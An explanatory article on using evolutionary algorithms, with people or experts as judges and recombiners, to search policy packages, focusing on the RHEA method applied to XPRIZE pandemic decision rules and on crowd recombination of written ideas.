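# Evolutionary search over policy proposals, with people as judges

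## How an evolutionary search over policy proposals works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps many candidate solutions at once, scores them, builds new candidates from the better ones, drops some of the worse ones, and repeats. It is usually used for problems like university timetables, crew schedules and structural engineering. Because the method needs only a way to vary a candidate and a way to score it, a candidate can also be a package of policy measures or a policy idea written in prose. People can take over almost any of the steps, such as writing the first proposals, combining them, judging them, or setting limits that the search may not cross.

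The idea of using Darwinian evolution to solve problems automatically dates from the 1950s. In *Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Schoenauer describe three separate beginnings in the 1960s: Fogel's evolutionary programming and Holland's genetic algorithm in the United States, and Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies in Germany. Since the early 1990s, researchers have treated all three as variants of one technology. The standard genetic algorithm represents each candidate as a string of zeros and ones, which suits a policy made up of yes-or-no measures.

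### Why policy invites this kind of search

Suppose a transport ministry has a list of measures and can adopt any subset of them. Each extra measure doubles the number of possible packages, so n measures give 2^n packages. Six measures give 64 packages, and twenty give about a million.

A long list would do no harm if the measures worked independently of one another. The ministry could assess each measure once and adopt every one whose benefit exceeds its cost. The trouble starts when measures interact. A lower speed limit may do little without cameras to enforce it, and then nobody can say what the speed limit is worth before knowing what else is in the package. The World Health Organization's road-safety package lists 22 interventions, which makes about 4.2 million combinations. The Greek road-safety observatory NRSO, in *WHO Save LIVES a road safety technical package 2017* (2017), describes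 the 22 as interrelated and recommends putting them in place together. (This is advice, and it comes without an estimate of how much any two measures add to each other.)

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, which considers 31 measures against political manipulation by generative AI, such as labels on AI-assisted news and digital literacy lessons in schools. These measures can be combined into 2^31 packages, a little over two billion. A panel that judged one package a minute without stopping would need about four thousand years. Barnett and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm to look for several local optima, meaning packages that no small change improves, instead of the single best package. They offer the resulting packages as a starting point for deliberation, which is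 a sensible aim for the method.

A huge number of combinations doesn't by itself justify using evolution, though. Choosing a subset of measures is a combinatorial problem, and Eiben and Schoenauer concede that on such problems evolutionary methods alone can't compete with the classical heuristics of operations research, and that the great successes came from hybrids of the two. If the ministry had a simple formula for the value of a package, a specialist would probably use another method. The case for evolution is stronger when no such formula exists and the score comes from outside, from a simulation or from people, because the algorithm needs only the score itself.

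### The loop

Each candidate is a proposal, and all the proposals held at one time form the population. Each round that replaces some of them is a generation.

The search begins with an initial population, usually drawn at random and as evenly as possible across the space of candidates. It is also common to include some known good solutions, which is tempting for policy because ministries already have many proposals. Eiben and Schoenauer warn that starting with no bias is better than starting with a wrong one. If all the included proposals come from one school of thought, recombination can only rearrange that school's ideas.

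Each proposal then gets a score, called its fitness, which the algorithm uses to decide which proposals survive and which to recombine. The score can come from a formula or from an outcome predictor, a model that estimates what a policy would do, since nobody can try a policy thousands of times. People can also grade proposals directly or compare them in pairs, in which case a method such as Elo ratings turns the comparisons into scores. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, scoring takes 99% of the computation in most real problems, but when people do the scoring, the scarce resource is their attention.

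Then the algorithm selects parents. In roulette-wheel selection, a proposal's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, so proposals scoring 5, 4 and 1 have chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. But a proposal with a score far above the rest soon fills the population with its offspring. Tournament selection, which is more common, draws a few proposals at random and picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters in a tournament, and larger tournaments favour high-scoring proposals more.

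Selection pressure is how strongly the algorithm favours higher-scoring proposals over lower-scoring ones. The chemistry survey *Pure and Hybrid Evolutionary Computing in Global Optimization of Chemical Structures* (2015) describes the trade-off. Low pressure wastes time, while high pressure makes the population settle quickly but raises the chance of premature convergence, where all the proposals crowd into one narrow region before the search has found the good ones. Once a population has converged, a panel of judges is reading twenty near-copies of the same proposal, and each takes as much effort to judge as a new one would. Designers can counter this with more mutation or with niching, which lowers the fitness of proposals that closely resemble others.

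The selected parents produce new proposals. Recombination, or crossover, makes a proposal from parts of two or more existing ones. Mutation changes a single proposal, usually by a small random step such as switching one measure on or off. Researchers argued for a long time over whether recombination is useful. Holland's followers thought it essential, while the evolutionary programmers did without it and later claimed that it could do harm. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, recombination is probably worth using if candidates can be combined in a way that is meaningful in the problem domain, and otherwise mutation alone may be enough.

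Each generation ends with replacement, in which either parents and offspring compete for places in the next population or the offspring replace all the parents. In the second case, the best proposal so far can be lost. Elitism guards against this by copying the fittest few proposals unchanged into the next generation. *Evolutionary design of photometric systems and its application to Gaia*, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to design filters for a space telescope, reports significant performance gains from elitism.

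The search usually stops after a fixed number of evaluations, though it can instead stop when the best fitness has not improved for a set time. Neither rule guarantees that the winner is the best possible proposal. Because so much of the process is random, Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run meaningless and say that experiments typically use more than 15 independent runs. They add a point that is useful for policy: when the aim is to find one very good design once, a wide spread between runs is welcome as long as the average isn't too bad. If people judge the proposals, 15 runs require 15 times as much judging as one.

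### Who does which job

A program can score a timetable, but it can't compute whether a picture is attractive or a tune pleasant. For such cases researchers use interactive evolution, in which a person replaces the fitness function. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method and traced it back to Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings by repeatedly picking the ones he liked and letting a program mutate them. The survey includes very little work on policy. Of the 252 entries in Takagi's count by topic, 42 concern graphic art and animation, 29 industrial design, and one a social system.

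The main technical trouble that Takagi found was fatigue. The judge can only compare as many candidates as fit on a screen or in memory, and 10 or 20 generations is usually the most that a person will sit through. Twenty candidates over twenty generations comes to 400 judgments, and many of Takagi's judges were looking at pictures, which takes seconds. Reading 400 policy packages is a much bigger request. On the other hand, the algorithm copes fairly well with judges who waver. Takagi reports simulations that used the measured fluctuation of real people's ratings, and the fluctuation made little difference. (This concerns random wavering. A mistake that all the judges share would not cancel out.)

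In interactive evolution, the computer makes the new candidates. Alexander Kosorukoff argued in *Human Based Genetic Algorithm* that this confines people to the role of critic when they would naturally rather create, and he proposed a search in which people do the recombining as well as the judging. Cheng and Kosorukoff gave a practical reason as well in *Interactive One-Max Problem Allows to Compare the Performance of Interactive and Human-Based*, writing in 2004 that nobody yet knew how to make a computer recombine texts in natural language. Their example is the Free Knowledge Exchange, a 1998 website for collaborative problem solving, where users made new texts out of old ones with cut-and-paste controls. They call it the first application of the human-based genetic algorithm, though Kosorukoff founded the site himself.

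| Kind of search | Who makes new proposals | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | Computer | Computer |
| Interactive evolution | Computer | People |
| Human-based genetic algorithm | People | People |

In every row of the table, people can also write the first population and set the limits. In a human-based genetic algorithm, the computer mostly stores the population and decides which proposals to show to whom. Nickerson (2013), in *Human-Based Evolutionary Computing*, recommends this arrangement for crowds working on problems that, like most policy problems, are hard to formalise and need human judgment both to produce alternatives and to evaluate them.

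Cheng and Kosorukoff used a toy task to test whether it helps to let people create as well as judge. Ten people steered a population of 16 colours towards white, either by selecting colours only or by selecting and also adjusting them. In one version of the algorithm, and on the strictest of three measures of whiteness, adjusting cut the number of generations from 27 to 11. Each generation took longer, so the total time fell less sharply, from about 148 seconds to 104. Even this modest gain is uncertain, because everyone did the selecting-only task before the corresponding task with adjustment. Practice may account for some of the difference, though growing tiredness would have had the opposite effect. The goal was also easier to recognise than a good policy, since everyone knows white when they see it.

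In that experiment, if a colour came from crossover, the person could drag a slider to move the point where the computer had cut the two parents.

### One generation by hand

Take six road-safety measures and write a package as six bits, with 1 for a measure that is in and 0 for one that is out. Each measure brings a benefit of 2 and costs 1.5. Measures 1 and 2 (say, a lower speed limit and the cameras to enforce it) add a further 4 when both are in. Measures 3 and 4 together (say, a lower alcohol limit and roadside breath tests) add a further 3. Measures 5 and 6 interact with nothing. The figures are invented. If x₁ is the first bit, x₂ the second and so on, the fitness of a package is

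F = 0.5 × (number of measures) + 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃x₄

Let the population be 110000, which scores 5, 001100, which scores 4, 010010, which scores 1, and 000001, which scores 0.5. Run tournaments between two different proposals drawn at random. The best proposal then wins half of them, the second-best a third, the next a sixth, and the worst none. Say the two leaders become parents. The algorithm cuts both strings at the same place and joins the left part of 110000 to the right part of 001100. There are five places to cut:

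| Cut after bit | New proposal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101100 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 111100 | 9 |
| 3 | 110100 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 110000 | 5 |
| 5 | 110000 | 5 |

The cut after the second bit passes on both pairs whole, so the new proposal gets both bonuses. The cut after the first bit passes on the speed limit without the cameras, so the result scores less than the better parent. The last two cuts reproduce that parent. Recombination helps here when it keeps interacting parts together, and a random cut does that for both pairs one time in five. In language borrowed from genetics, the parts that make a candidate good are its building blocks, and the hope behind crossover is that the benefits of blocks from different parents will add up.

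Whether the speed limit and the cameras stay together depends on the arbitrary order of the list. If the ministry had listed the cameras sixth, every possible cut would have separated them from the speed limit. A person combining the proposals can avoid this problem, because anyone who reads the two measures can see that they belong together. With Cheng and Kosorukoff's slider, that person could move the cut from the first bit to the second and raise the score from 4.5 to 9.

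Neither parent contains measure 5 or 6, so no cut can add them, but mutation can. Of the six possible one-bit changes to 111100, two raise the score to 9.5, and the other four break up a pair and lower the score to 4.5 or 5.5.

The cut after the second bit also produces a second child from the remaining pieces, 000000, which adopts nothing and scores 0. If old and new proposals compete for four places, the next generation, before any mutation, is 111100, 110000, 001100 and 010010. The average fitness has risen from about 2.6 to 4.75. Elitism would have mattered if the cut had come after the first bit, because without any old proposals kept, the best score would have fallen from 5 to 4.5.

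(A spreadsheet could of course score all 64 packages at once. It would show that adopting everything wins, with 10, because in this example every measure pays for itself.)

The single score fixes how much benefit is worth how much cost, a question that a minister might want to keep open. The alternative is to score benefit and cost separately. Package 110000 then has a benefit of 8 at a cost of 3, and 001100 has a benefit of 7 at the same cost, so nobody with these two goals would choose 001100. Package 111100 has a benefit of 15 at a cost of 6, and the choice between it and 110000 depends on the budget. A package is on the Pareto front if no other package is better on one goal without being worse on another. Here the front contains 16 of the 64 packages, from doing nothing to doing everything, and someone still has to choose among them. Eiben and Schoenauer note that special selection methods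 can spread a population along the whole front with only a fraction more computing time than a search on a single goal takes.

These results depend on the figures 2, 1.5, 4 and 3. If the speed-camera bonus were 0 instead of 4, 110000 would fall from 5 points to 1 and lose its lead to 001100. The loop would still run, since no step in it tests the figures. A real project has to get them from somebody. Barnett and colleagues rated the costs themselves, as a panel, and asked lay people which measures they wanted. They estimated the reduction in harm with a language model aligned to lay people's ratings, and they stress that it estimates perceived rather than actual reduction. The six-bit example has no such source for its benefits.

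## Recombining expert decision rules

A computer could cut and join the road-safety packages because they all had the same form, six bits in a fixed order. But experts rarely give advice in a common form. One epidemiologist may offer a simulation and another a list of if-then rules, and half of the list can't be joined to part of the simulation.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) describe RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI), a way around this problem. They work at Cognizant AI Labs, the research group of an IT company. RHEA's proposals are decision rules, which take in a situation and return a package, instead of fixed packages. For example, "close the schools" is a fixed package, while "close the schools if cases have doubled in a week" is a decision rule.

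RHEA has four steps: define, gather, distil and evolve. The organisers first define the problem by fixing what information a rule receives, which measures it can prescribe and which outcomes count. They also need an outcome predictor to score the rules. They then gather rules from experts, who may build them in any way they like as long as the inputs and outputs fit the definition. To distil each rule into a neural network that behaves in roughly the same way, the organisers run the rule on many situations, record what it prescribes, and train the network to prescribe the same. Every proposal is then a list of numbers (the network's weights), and if all the networks have the same layout, an evolutionary algorithm can recombine them.

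### Three experts and ten measures

Meyerson and colleagues first show the method on an invented problem. There are ten measures and seven situations, and a decision rule prescribes a package for each situation, so 2^70 rules are possible (about 10^21). The cost of a rule is the number of measures it prescribes over all seven situations. Nearly all packages have a utility of 0, and these are the exceptions:

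| Situation | Measures in the package | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |
| Any | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 |

Three experts submit rules. One specialist prescribes measures 1 and 2 in situation A and nothing in any other situation. Another prescribes measures 3, 4 and 5 in situation B only. A generalist prescribes measures 7, 8, 9 and 10 in every situation.

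A common way to combine experts is a weighted ensemble, in which the experts vote and each vote has the same weight in every situation. If the ensemble adopts the generalist's measures, it therefore adopts them in every situation. In situation A, adding them to the specialist's useful pair produces a package of six that is worth nothing. The highest total an ensemble can reach is 7, at a cost of 28, by following the generalist alone.

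A mixture of experts chooses which expert to follow in each situation. It can use the specialists in A and B and the generalist in the other five situations, which achieves the same total of 7 at a lower cost of 25. But in each situation, it can only use what the experts prescribe for that situation. The second specialist prescribes nothing in A, so measures 3, 4 and 5 are unavailable there.

Recombination changes the measures within rules. It can take measures 3, 4 and 5 from the rule for situation B and add them to measures 1 and 2 in situation A, which raises the utility there from 1 to 2. A mutation can then add measure 6, which no expert suggested, and raise the utility to 3. In situation B, the same package has a utility of 4, and dropping measure 5, which is superfluous there, raises that to 5. With these packages, a rule can reach a total utility of 11 at a cost of 23.

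Starting from measures 3, 4 and 5 in situation B, nobody could reach the best package by adding one measure at a time, because the package has no value until it also includes measures 1, 2 and 6. The search reaches the best package through situation A.

Evolution without the experts has trouble getting started. In situations A and B, only 4 of the 1,024 possible packages have any value, and in the other situations only 1 does. If a starting population picks its packages at random, about one rule in eighty scores above zero in any situation. The rest all score zero, however close their packages are to a valuable one, so selection has no basis for choosing among them. Each extra measure on the list halves the chance that a random rule scores above zero. Meyerson and colleagues ran 100 trials for each length of list. RHEA found the complete Pareto front every time, with up to 50 measures, while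 evolution alone did not find it reliably even with ten.

This shows that recombination can find solutions that ensembles and mixtures miss, but not how often real policy problems look like this one. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the utility table to contain the kinds of interaction that RHEA is meant to handle, and they gave the two specialists exactly the pieces that the good packages need. They also put the experts' rules back into the population in every generation, so the search could not lose them. They concede that RHEA would fail on a hard problem for which no useful and diverse experts exist, and would be unnecessary on an easy one.

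### The pandemic competition

The real test used entries to the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a competition that Cognizant ran with XPRIZE, which holds contests with large cash prizes. According to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*, teams built models from November 2020 to January 2021 to predict COVID-19 cases. The teams with the best predictions then wrote decision rules that aimed to keep new cases few and restrictions mild.

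The rules could use 12 kinds of measure, including school closings, limits on gatherings, testing and face coverings. Each measure has a scale from 0 (no action) to at most 4, based on Oxford University's database of government responses. The burden of a day's policy is the sum of the 12 levels, with a maximum of 34. The rules had to work for 235 countries and regions. A single region has about 10^620 possible schedules over 90 days.

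Meyerson and colleagues report 102 participating teams from 23 countries and 169 submitted decision rules, but most of the teams never reached the stage of writing rules. Mila, a Quebec AI institute whose researchers led one of the finalist teams, counts 48 finalists from 17 countries. The 169 rules may have come from even fewer teams, since Cognizant's *Phase 2*, which gives scores for each team's contribution to the evolved rules, lists only 22. A team could submit several rules, from lenient to strict.

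To distil a rule, Meyerson and colleagues collected its prescriptions from the competition for ten 90-day periods in all the regions, which gave about 212,000 examples per rule. They then trained a network to minimise the average difference between its prescribed levels and the rule's. The network takes the daily number of cases per 100,000 residents over the past 21 days and outputs the levels of the 12 measures for the next day.

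This step can lose much of what was in the original rule. The organisers had encouraged teams to use their special knowledge of certain regions, but the network's input doesn't include the region. If two regions have had the same 21 days of cases, the network prescribes the same measures for both, even if the original rule treated them differently. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for rules that drew on other data.

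They checked the copies by ranking the original rules by cases and by cost, ranking the copies the same way, and comparing the two orders. The rank correlation was about 0.7 for both goals, where 1 would mean an identical order. They call the distillation successful and argue that a figure much closer to 1 is unlikely, because many rules have nearly the same results and swap places easily. That is a fair point about the ranks, but 0.7 still leaves room for quite a few copies that behave differently from the originals, and they later treat the copies as the human solutions in the experiment.

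### Mixing the weights of two networks

The evolve step uses evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription (ESP), where the "surrogate" is the outcome predictor. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes its operators. Recombination is uniform crossover, in which the child takes each weight from one parent or the other at random. Mutation then multiplies each of the child's weights, with a probability of 10%, by a random factor drawn from a normal distribution around 1, N(1, 0.1). Most mutations therefore make a weight somewhat larger or smaller, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

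Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, used the same operators with a mutation probability of 20% in an earlier attempt to evolve pandemic rules from scratch. Their networks had 21 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output for each of eight measures, so each proposal was a list of just under a thousand numbers. Meyerson and colleagues based their networks on this design. They refer to the ESP work for the operators and don't give a mutation rate of their own.

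Uniform crossover makes the order of the list irrelevant, which solves the problem of the cameras in sixth place, but it breaks up groups more often. If the computer had used it on the two leading road-safety packages, the child would have received both useful pairs whole one time in 16, compared with one time in five for a single random cut.

Networks bring a further difficulty that bits don't have. Bit 2 means cameras in every package, but a weight has no fixed meaning. Two networks can follow the same rule with their hidden units in a different order, and a child that mixes them weight by weight may then behave like neither parent. The evidence that mixing works anyway is that, in the pandemic experiment, a child's cost usually lay between the costs of its parents. Meyerson and colleagues plot the same relation for cases. (The plotted values are averages over many children, so there could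 still be plenty of duds.)

The three-expert example avoids the difficulty because its search recombined lists of if-then rules instead of networks. The pandemic experiment therefore has no direct counterpart to the step of adding measures 3, 4 and 5 to measures 1 and 2, and it's much harder to say what a child has inherited there.

The population of 200 consisted of 169 distilled rules and 31 random networks. If a team had submitted many rules, each had a lower chance of reproduction, so the team had no advantage over one that had submitted a single rule. The search used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that selects for the whole Pareto front. Each of the 10 independent runs lasted 100 generations and took about nine hours on 16 processor cores. The task was to prescribe measures for 90 days from 12 February 2021 in the 20 regions with the most deaths up to then. The search did not use the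 other 215 regions.

### Did the evolved rules beat the experts?

Meyerson and colleagues used five metrics to compare RHEA's final rules with the distilled expert rules, rules evolved from random networks, and random networks that had not evolved. To illustrate the metrics with invented figures, suppose the old front has one rule with a cost of 10 and 400 cases and another with a cost of 20 and 200 cases. The new front has one rule with a cost of 10 and 300 cases and another with a cost of 24 and 150 cases. With no measures, there would be 600 cases.

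| Metric | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination rate | Share of the old front that some new rule beats on one goal without losing on the other | 50% |
| Maximum case reduction | Largest drop in cases that a new rule brings without extra cost | 100 cases |
| Hypervolume improvement | Growth of the area between the front and a worst point, here a cost of 34 with 600 cases | 1,100 |
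| Uniform R1 | Share of all cost levels from 0 to 34 at which the nearest rule on the combined front is new | 79% |
| Empirical R1 | The same share, with each cost level weighted by how many governments were near it | 0% if all governments are between 16 and 21 |

RHEA did substantially better than the alternatives on all five. Its rules dominated about 75% of the front of distilled expert rules, and its empirical R1 was close to 100%. The distilled rules were clearly better than random networks, so they carried over useful knowledge. Evolution from random networks sometimes found better rules than the distilled ones, but it still did worse than RHEA.

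The comparison with the experts is less impressive than it looks. RHEA starts with the distilled rules in its population and tends to keep good ones, so it was very unlikely to do worse than them by its own scoring. It was also compared with the experts on the same 20 regions and 90 days, and with the same predictor, that it had used in its search. Meyerson and colleagues report no results for other dates or regions. The experts, by contrast, had to write rules that would work across 235 regions and under varying relative costs of the measures.

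In a 2025 award entry for human-competitive results in evolutionary computing, Meyerson and colleagues claim that RHEA outperformed each team's submissions and all of them combined. They disclose that they helped to design the competition and that RHEA did not take part in it. But the published metrics compare RHEA with distilled copies of the submissions, which can perform worse or better than the originals.

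Evolution from scratch is a fairer comparison because it used the same predictor, regions and number of generations as RHEA. RHEA still beat it, which is decent evidence that the experts' rules were a better starting point than random ones. It is an open question whether a much longer search from scratch would match RHEA.

Both R1 metrics also don't measure the size of the improvement. If a new rule results in just one fewer case than an old rule of the same cost, it is credited with the whole share of that cost level. An empirical R1 near 100% means that RHEA was nearly always ahead at the cost levels governments had chosen, but possibly by very little.

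### Credit for the contributors

Because every child has recorded parents, Meyerson and colleagues could trace the final rules back to the submissions. A submission's ancestry is 100% itself, and a child gets the average of its parents' percentages. A child of rules X and Y is 50% X and 50% Y, and if that child is crossed with Z, their child is 25% X, 25% Y and 50% Z. A submission's contribution is its average percentage across the rules on the final Pareto front.

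The competition judged a team's quality partly by a related figure, its average share in the whole population over all generations. In Cognizant's results, the top team has 21% of the ancestry, the top six together have about 75%, and the last eight together have about 1%. These figures differ little between the ten runs.

This way of assigning credit tracks descent and doesn't measure whether the inherited weights do anything useful. A parent gets half the credit even if mutation and later selection have removed everything of value that came from it. Rerunning the search without a team's rules could show what that team added, but each run would take nine hours.

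In the tracing, contribution and performance were correlated, but some teams with unimpressive submissions made large contributions to the final front. In their conference slides, Meyerson and colleagues call this "sleeper knowledge" and conclude that organisers should invite a wide range of experts, including some whose ideas have no obvious practical use. The three-expert example shows how this could happen, because measures 3, 4 and 5 are worth only 1 in their own situation, but the best packages in both A and B need at least two of them. There are other possible explanations for the pandemic data, however. A copy may have performed better than the poor original, or a mediocre rule may have left many descendants because it filled a gap in the population, say at an unusual cost level.

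### What the predictor left out

All the case numbers come from the competition's reference predictor. Miikkulainen and colleagues describe an earlier version, which estimates the factor R by which smoothed daily cases change from one day to the next:

R = (1 − g) × h

Here h is the growth factor of the disease itself, estimated from the past 21 days of growth, and g, a number between 0 and 1, is the effect of the measures over the same 21 days. If h is 1.1 and g is 0.15, then R is 0.935 and cases fall by 6.5% a day. The model also lowers its forecast as the share of the population with a recorded infection rises, on the assumption that everyone who has recovered is fully immune. To forecast further ahead, it uses each day's forecast as input for the next day's.

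Miikkulainen and colleagues tested this version on two weeks of May 2020 in the 20 countries with the most cases. Its predictions of new cases were off by 42% on average, which was better than every alternative they tried (simple linear regression was off by 64%). But the search relies on 90-day forecasts. If the predicted R is 1% too low every day, the forecast for day 90 is too low by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring immunity. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that errors can compound and recommend uncertainty estimates and human checks before anyone uses such rules.

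Some errors are more systematic. In retrospective predictions for Italy in March 2020, the predictor greatly overestimated how well the lockdown would work. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that Italians may have followed the rules less strictly than people did elsewhere and later, or that the population was older and more susceptible. The predictor's inputs did not include culture, age or population density. Vaccination and new variants, both important by February 2021, could affect its predictions only through past case counts.

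Miikkulainen and colleagues also forced the estimated effect of each measure to stay the same or grow as the measure gets stricter. They had little training data, and this constraint kept the predictions regular. The assumption is reasonable for most measures, but it prevents any search with this predictor from finding that a stricter measure backfires.

The cost calculation gives every policy measure equal weight, so going up a level on public information campaigns costs as much as going up a level on school closings. Meyerson and colleagues defend the equal weights as an unbiased way to demonstrate the technology, but say that real use would need costs calibrated for each region.

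The way cost is measured may also explain some of what RHEA discovered. The evolved rules concentrate on fewer measures than the experts' rules, change them more often and follow weekly rhythms more. Miikkulainen and colleagues had already found rules that opened and partly closed workplaces in alternating weeks, which they called creative. But the cost depends only on a measure's average level, so switching it on and off every week costs the same as keeping it constantly at the halfway level, even though the switching would probably be harder on parents and employers. Meyerson and colleagues reply that such schedules take some effort but are possible, since Portugal and France both used weekly rhythms for a time.

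The search selects rules with good predicted results, so it will also find rules whose results the predictor overestimates, a form of over-optimisation. The expert rules had less of this problem if the experts had not tuned them to the reference predictor, though some may have, since it was public. A better test would have scored all the rules with a second predictor that the search had never used, such as one of the many produced in the competition's first phase.

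### Choosing from the front

To help people choose a rule from the final front, Miikkulainen and colleagues built a website with a slider that runs through 20 rules, from the strictest to the most lenient, and shows the predicted cases for each country. For Italy on 18 May 2020, the strictest rule kept every measure at its maximum, while the most lenient lifted everything and let cases rise sharply. A rule from the middle lifted most measures but kept schools and workplaces closed, and cases still fell, only a little more slowly. Opening workplaces as well was likely to make cases rise.

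This way a minister can see what an extra restriction would achieve before deciding how much it is worth. Setting the weights before the search would require making that decision first. Miikkulainen and colleagues also planned a "scratchpad" where users could change a prescription by hand, for instance if a measure is unenforceable in their country, and see the new forecast.

The front does not show that some of its forecasts are less reliable than others. When Miikkulainen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the forecasts, it was small for strict rules but often grew dramatically for lenient ones, because few countries had yet lifted their measures and the training data contained little evidence of what happens afterward. A government under pressure to reopen would therefore be choosing among the rules with the least reliable forecasts.

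Meyerson and colleagues also say that decision-makers would be likely to adopt RHEA's policies. They base this on the empirical R1, for which they assumed that governments around the world would keep the total stringency they had in force at the start date and pick the nearest rule on the combined front. No government official saw the front. Those who set the levels in 2021 had also decided which measures to use and how long to keep them, and they may have had reasons that a sum of 12 levels doesn't record. A government with a stringency of 15 might well refuse a schedule with the same total that closes workplaces every other week.

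Meyerson and colleagues don't report that any government used an evolved rule. Some competing teams worked with governments, and XPRIZE lists the winning team, Valencia IA4COVID, as a partner of the Valencian government, but that partnership concerns the team's own models. Meyerson and colleagues call evaluation with real users a critical step and describe it as political and civil work that their study did not do. They also want any such system to operate within existing democratic decision-making, under outside oversight.

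### Later applications

In principle, ESP can correct a faulty predictor. The full loop trains a predictor, evolves rules against it, applies the best rule in the real world, adds the results to the training data and starts again. If the rule does worse than predicted, the next predictor is trained on that result. Francon and colleagues tried this on a small artificial task with one input and one action. After 125 trials ESP had settled around the best rule, while evolution that used only real trials was still far from it after 1,000. The pandemic work stopped before the step of applying a rule in the real world.

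The group has since turned to other policy areas through Project Resilience, a platform that started under a UN initiative on AI. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023), which Young and colleagues later published in *Environmental Data Science*, uses ESP to look for rules that change how an area divides its land between uses such as forest and farming. The predictor estimates the carbon emissions from the change. The data go back 175 years, according to UT Austin's *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use*. As with the pandemic rules, a measure that is easy to compute stands in for the cost. Here it is the percentage of the area that changes use, so converting a hectare of pasture counts the same as converting a hectare of orchard.

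Cognizant's *Project Resilience* page describes a climate policy tool that generates and evaluates scenarios with En-ROADS, a simulator in which users set policies on energy, technology and investment. Meyerson and colleagues had proposed using En-ROADS as a predictor for RHEA and having climate experts supply the first policies.

Researchers do retrain the predictor in work on adding chlorine to drinking water. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (2025) describes how a Project Resilience group used ESP to enter a competition on this problem. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), the predictor learns first from an initial dataset, then from a mixture of that data and new results from the best evolved controllers. This can improve its predictions for the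 kinds of controllers the search is exploring. Retraining is practical here because a simulator of the water network can supply the new results, and the predictor is needed only to save the time of running the simulator.

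## Recombining proposals written in prose

RHEA could mix two decision rules weight by weight because all its networks had the same layout, but written proposals share no layout. If a computer cut two of them in half and joined the pieces, the result might begin with a lower alcohol limit for drivers and end with the fares on a night bus. To combine the two proposals sensibly, somebody has to notice that both would keep drunk people from driving, and then work out whether the bus should run on the roads where the police do breath tests.

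Recombining two proposals therefore requires a reader who understands both. For most of the method's history that reader had to be a person, as in the human-based genetic algorithm. Language models can now do this too, although most of the evidence of how well they do it comes from evaluations by other language models.

### Crowds that combine ideas

In *Cooks or cobblers?*, Yu and Nickerson (2011) recruited 1,047 people through an online marketplace to sketch chairs for children, evaluate the sketches and combine them. The first crowd drew chairs from scratch, and each later crowd combined the previous crowd's chairs into new ones. Other participants judged the third generation more creative than the first. The people combining chairs kept and modified existing features but also added their own, so they were recombining and mutating in one step.

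This leaves open whether the same people would have done just as well by drawing new chairs. Yu and Nickerson (2011) tested this with 540 participants in *Generating creative ideas through crowds*. Designs again became more creative in later generations, and combining designs produced more creative ideas than starting afresh. This is the most useful of the crowd results, because a ministry with a fixed budget for people's time has to choose between the same two tasks. Some of the advantage may come just from seeing other people's designs, since someone who starts afresh has no examples to build on or avoid.

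The next experiment used text instead of drawings. Sakamoto and Bao (2011), in *Testing tournament selection in creative problem solving using crowds*, asked for solutions to the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and 1,853 workers produced 468 of them. One crowd wrote initial ideas, another rated them, and a third combined pairs of ideas. A computer picked the pairs either at random or by tournament selection, which favours ideas with higher ratings. Creativity improved more with tournament selection than with random pairs.

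That result is more about selection than combination. Suppose four ideas score 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5, and a tournament picks the 6 and the 8 as parents. Even if combining them adds nothing and the child scores halfway between them, it gets a 7, which is 2 points above the original average. With randomly paired parents, the child would score 5 on average. Measuring what combination adds would require comparing each new idea with its own two parents.

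Sakamoto and Bao also collected 311 solutions from 311 experts. In *Crowdsourcing Creativity*, a one-page account of the study, Bao and Sakamoto (2011) report that a new crowd judged the crowd's five best solutions to be as creative as the experts' five best. Because the judges were also a crowd and were rating creativity, the result doesn't tell us which solutions would have removed more oil. Bao and Sakamoto add that the crowd rated the ideas from tournament-selected pairs as more creative than the initial ideas.

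A second 2011 paper, *Conceptual Combination versus Critical Combination* (Tanaka, Sakamoto and Kusumi), describes the gains as smaller. It cites an unpublished manuscript by Bao and Sakamoto on oil-spill solutions and says that later crowds improved on earlier ones little, if at all. Sakamoto is an author of all three papers, so this is unlikely to be a hostile reading. The two descriptions could both be true if the tournament pairs improved a little and the random pairs didn't.

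### Why chairs combine more easily than policies

Tanaka and colleagues suggest that text is hard to recombine because its parts are hard to align. Two chairs both have a seat, legs and a back, so a designer can put the back of one on the legs of the other. But two ideas for dealing with an oil spill may have no matching parts. If one is a new kind of cap for the well and the other is a scheme to pay fishermen for collecting oil, the payment scheme can't replace any part of the cap.

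A drawing also forces the designer to integrate the ideas being combined, because a sketch of one chair can't easily have two backs. A paragraph can hold any number of measures, so someone who can't see how two policies fit together can always write "do both" and still produce something that looks like a proposal.

The methods in the earlier sections avoided this problem by imposing a common form before the search began. Prose proposals can be given a similar structure by requiring each one to state separately what the measure is, who carries it out, who pays and how it will be enforced. A person can then combine the measure from one parent with the enforcement from the other. However, an idea that doesn't fit the headings will lose whatever was unusual about it.

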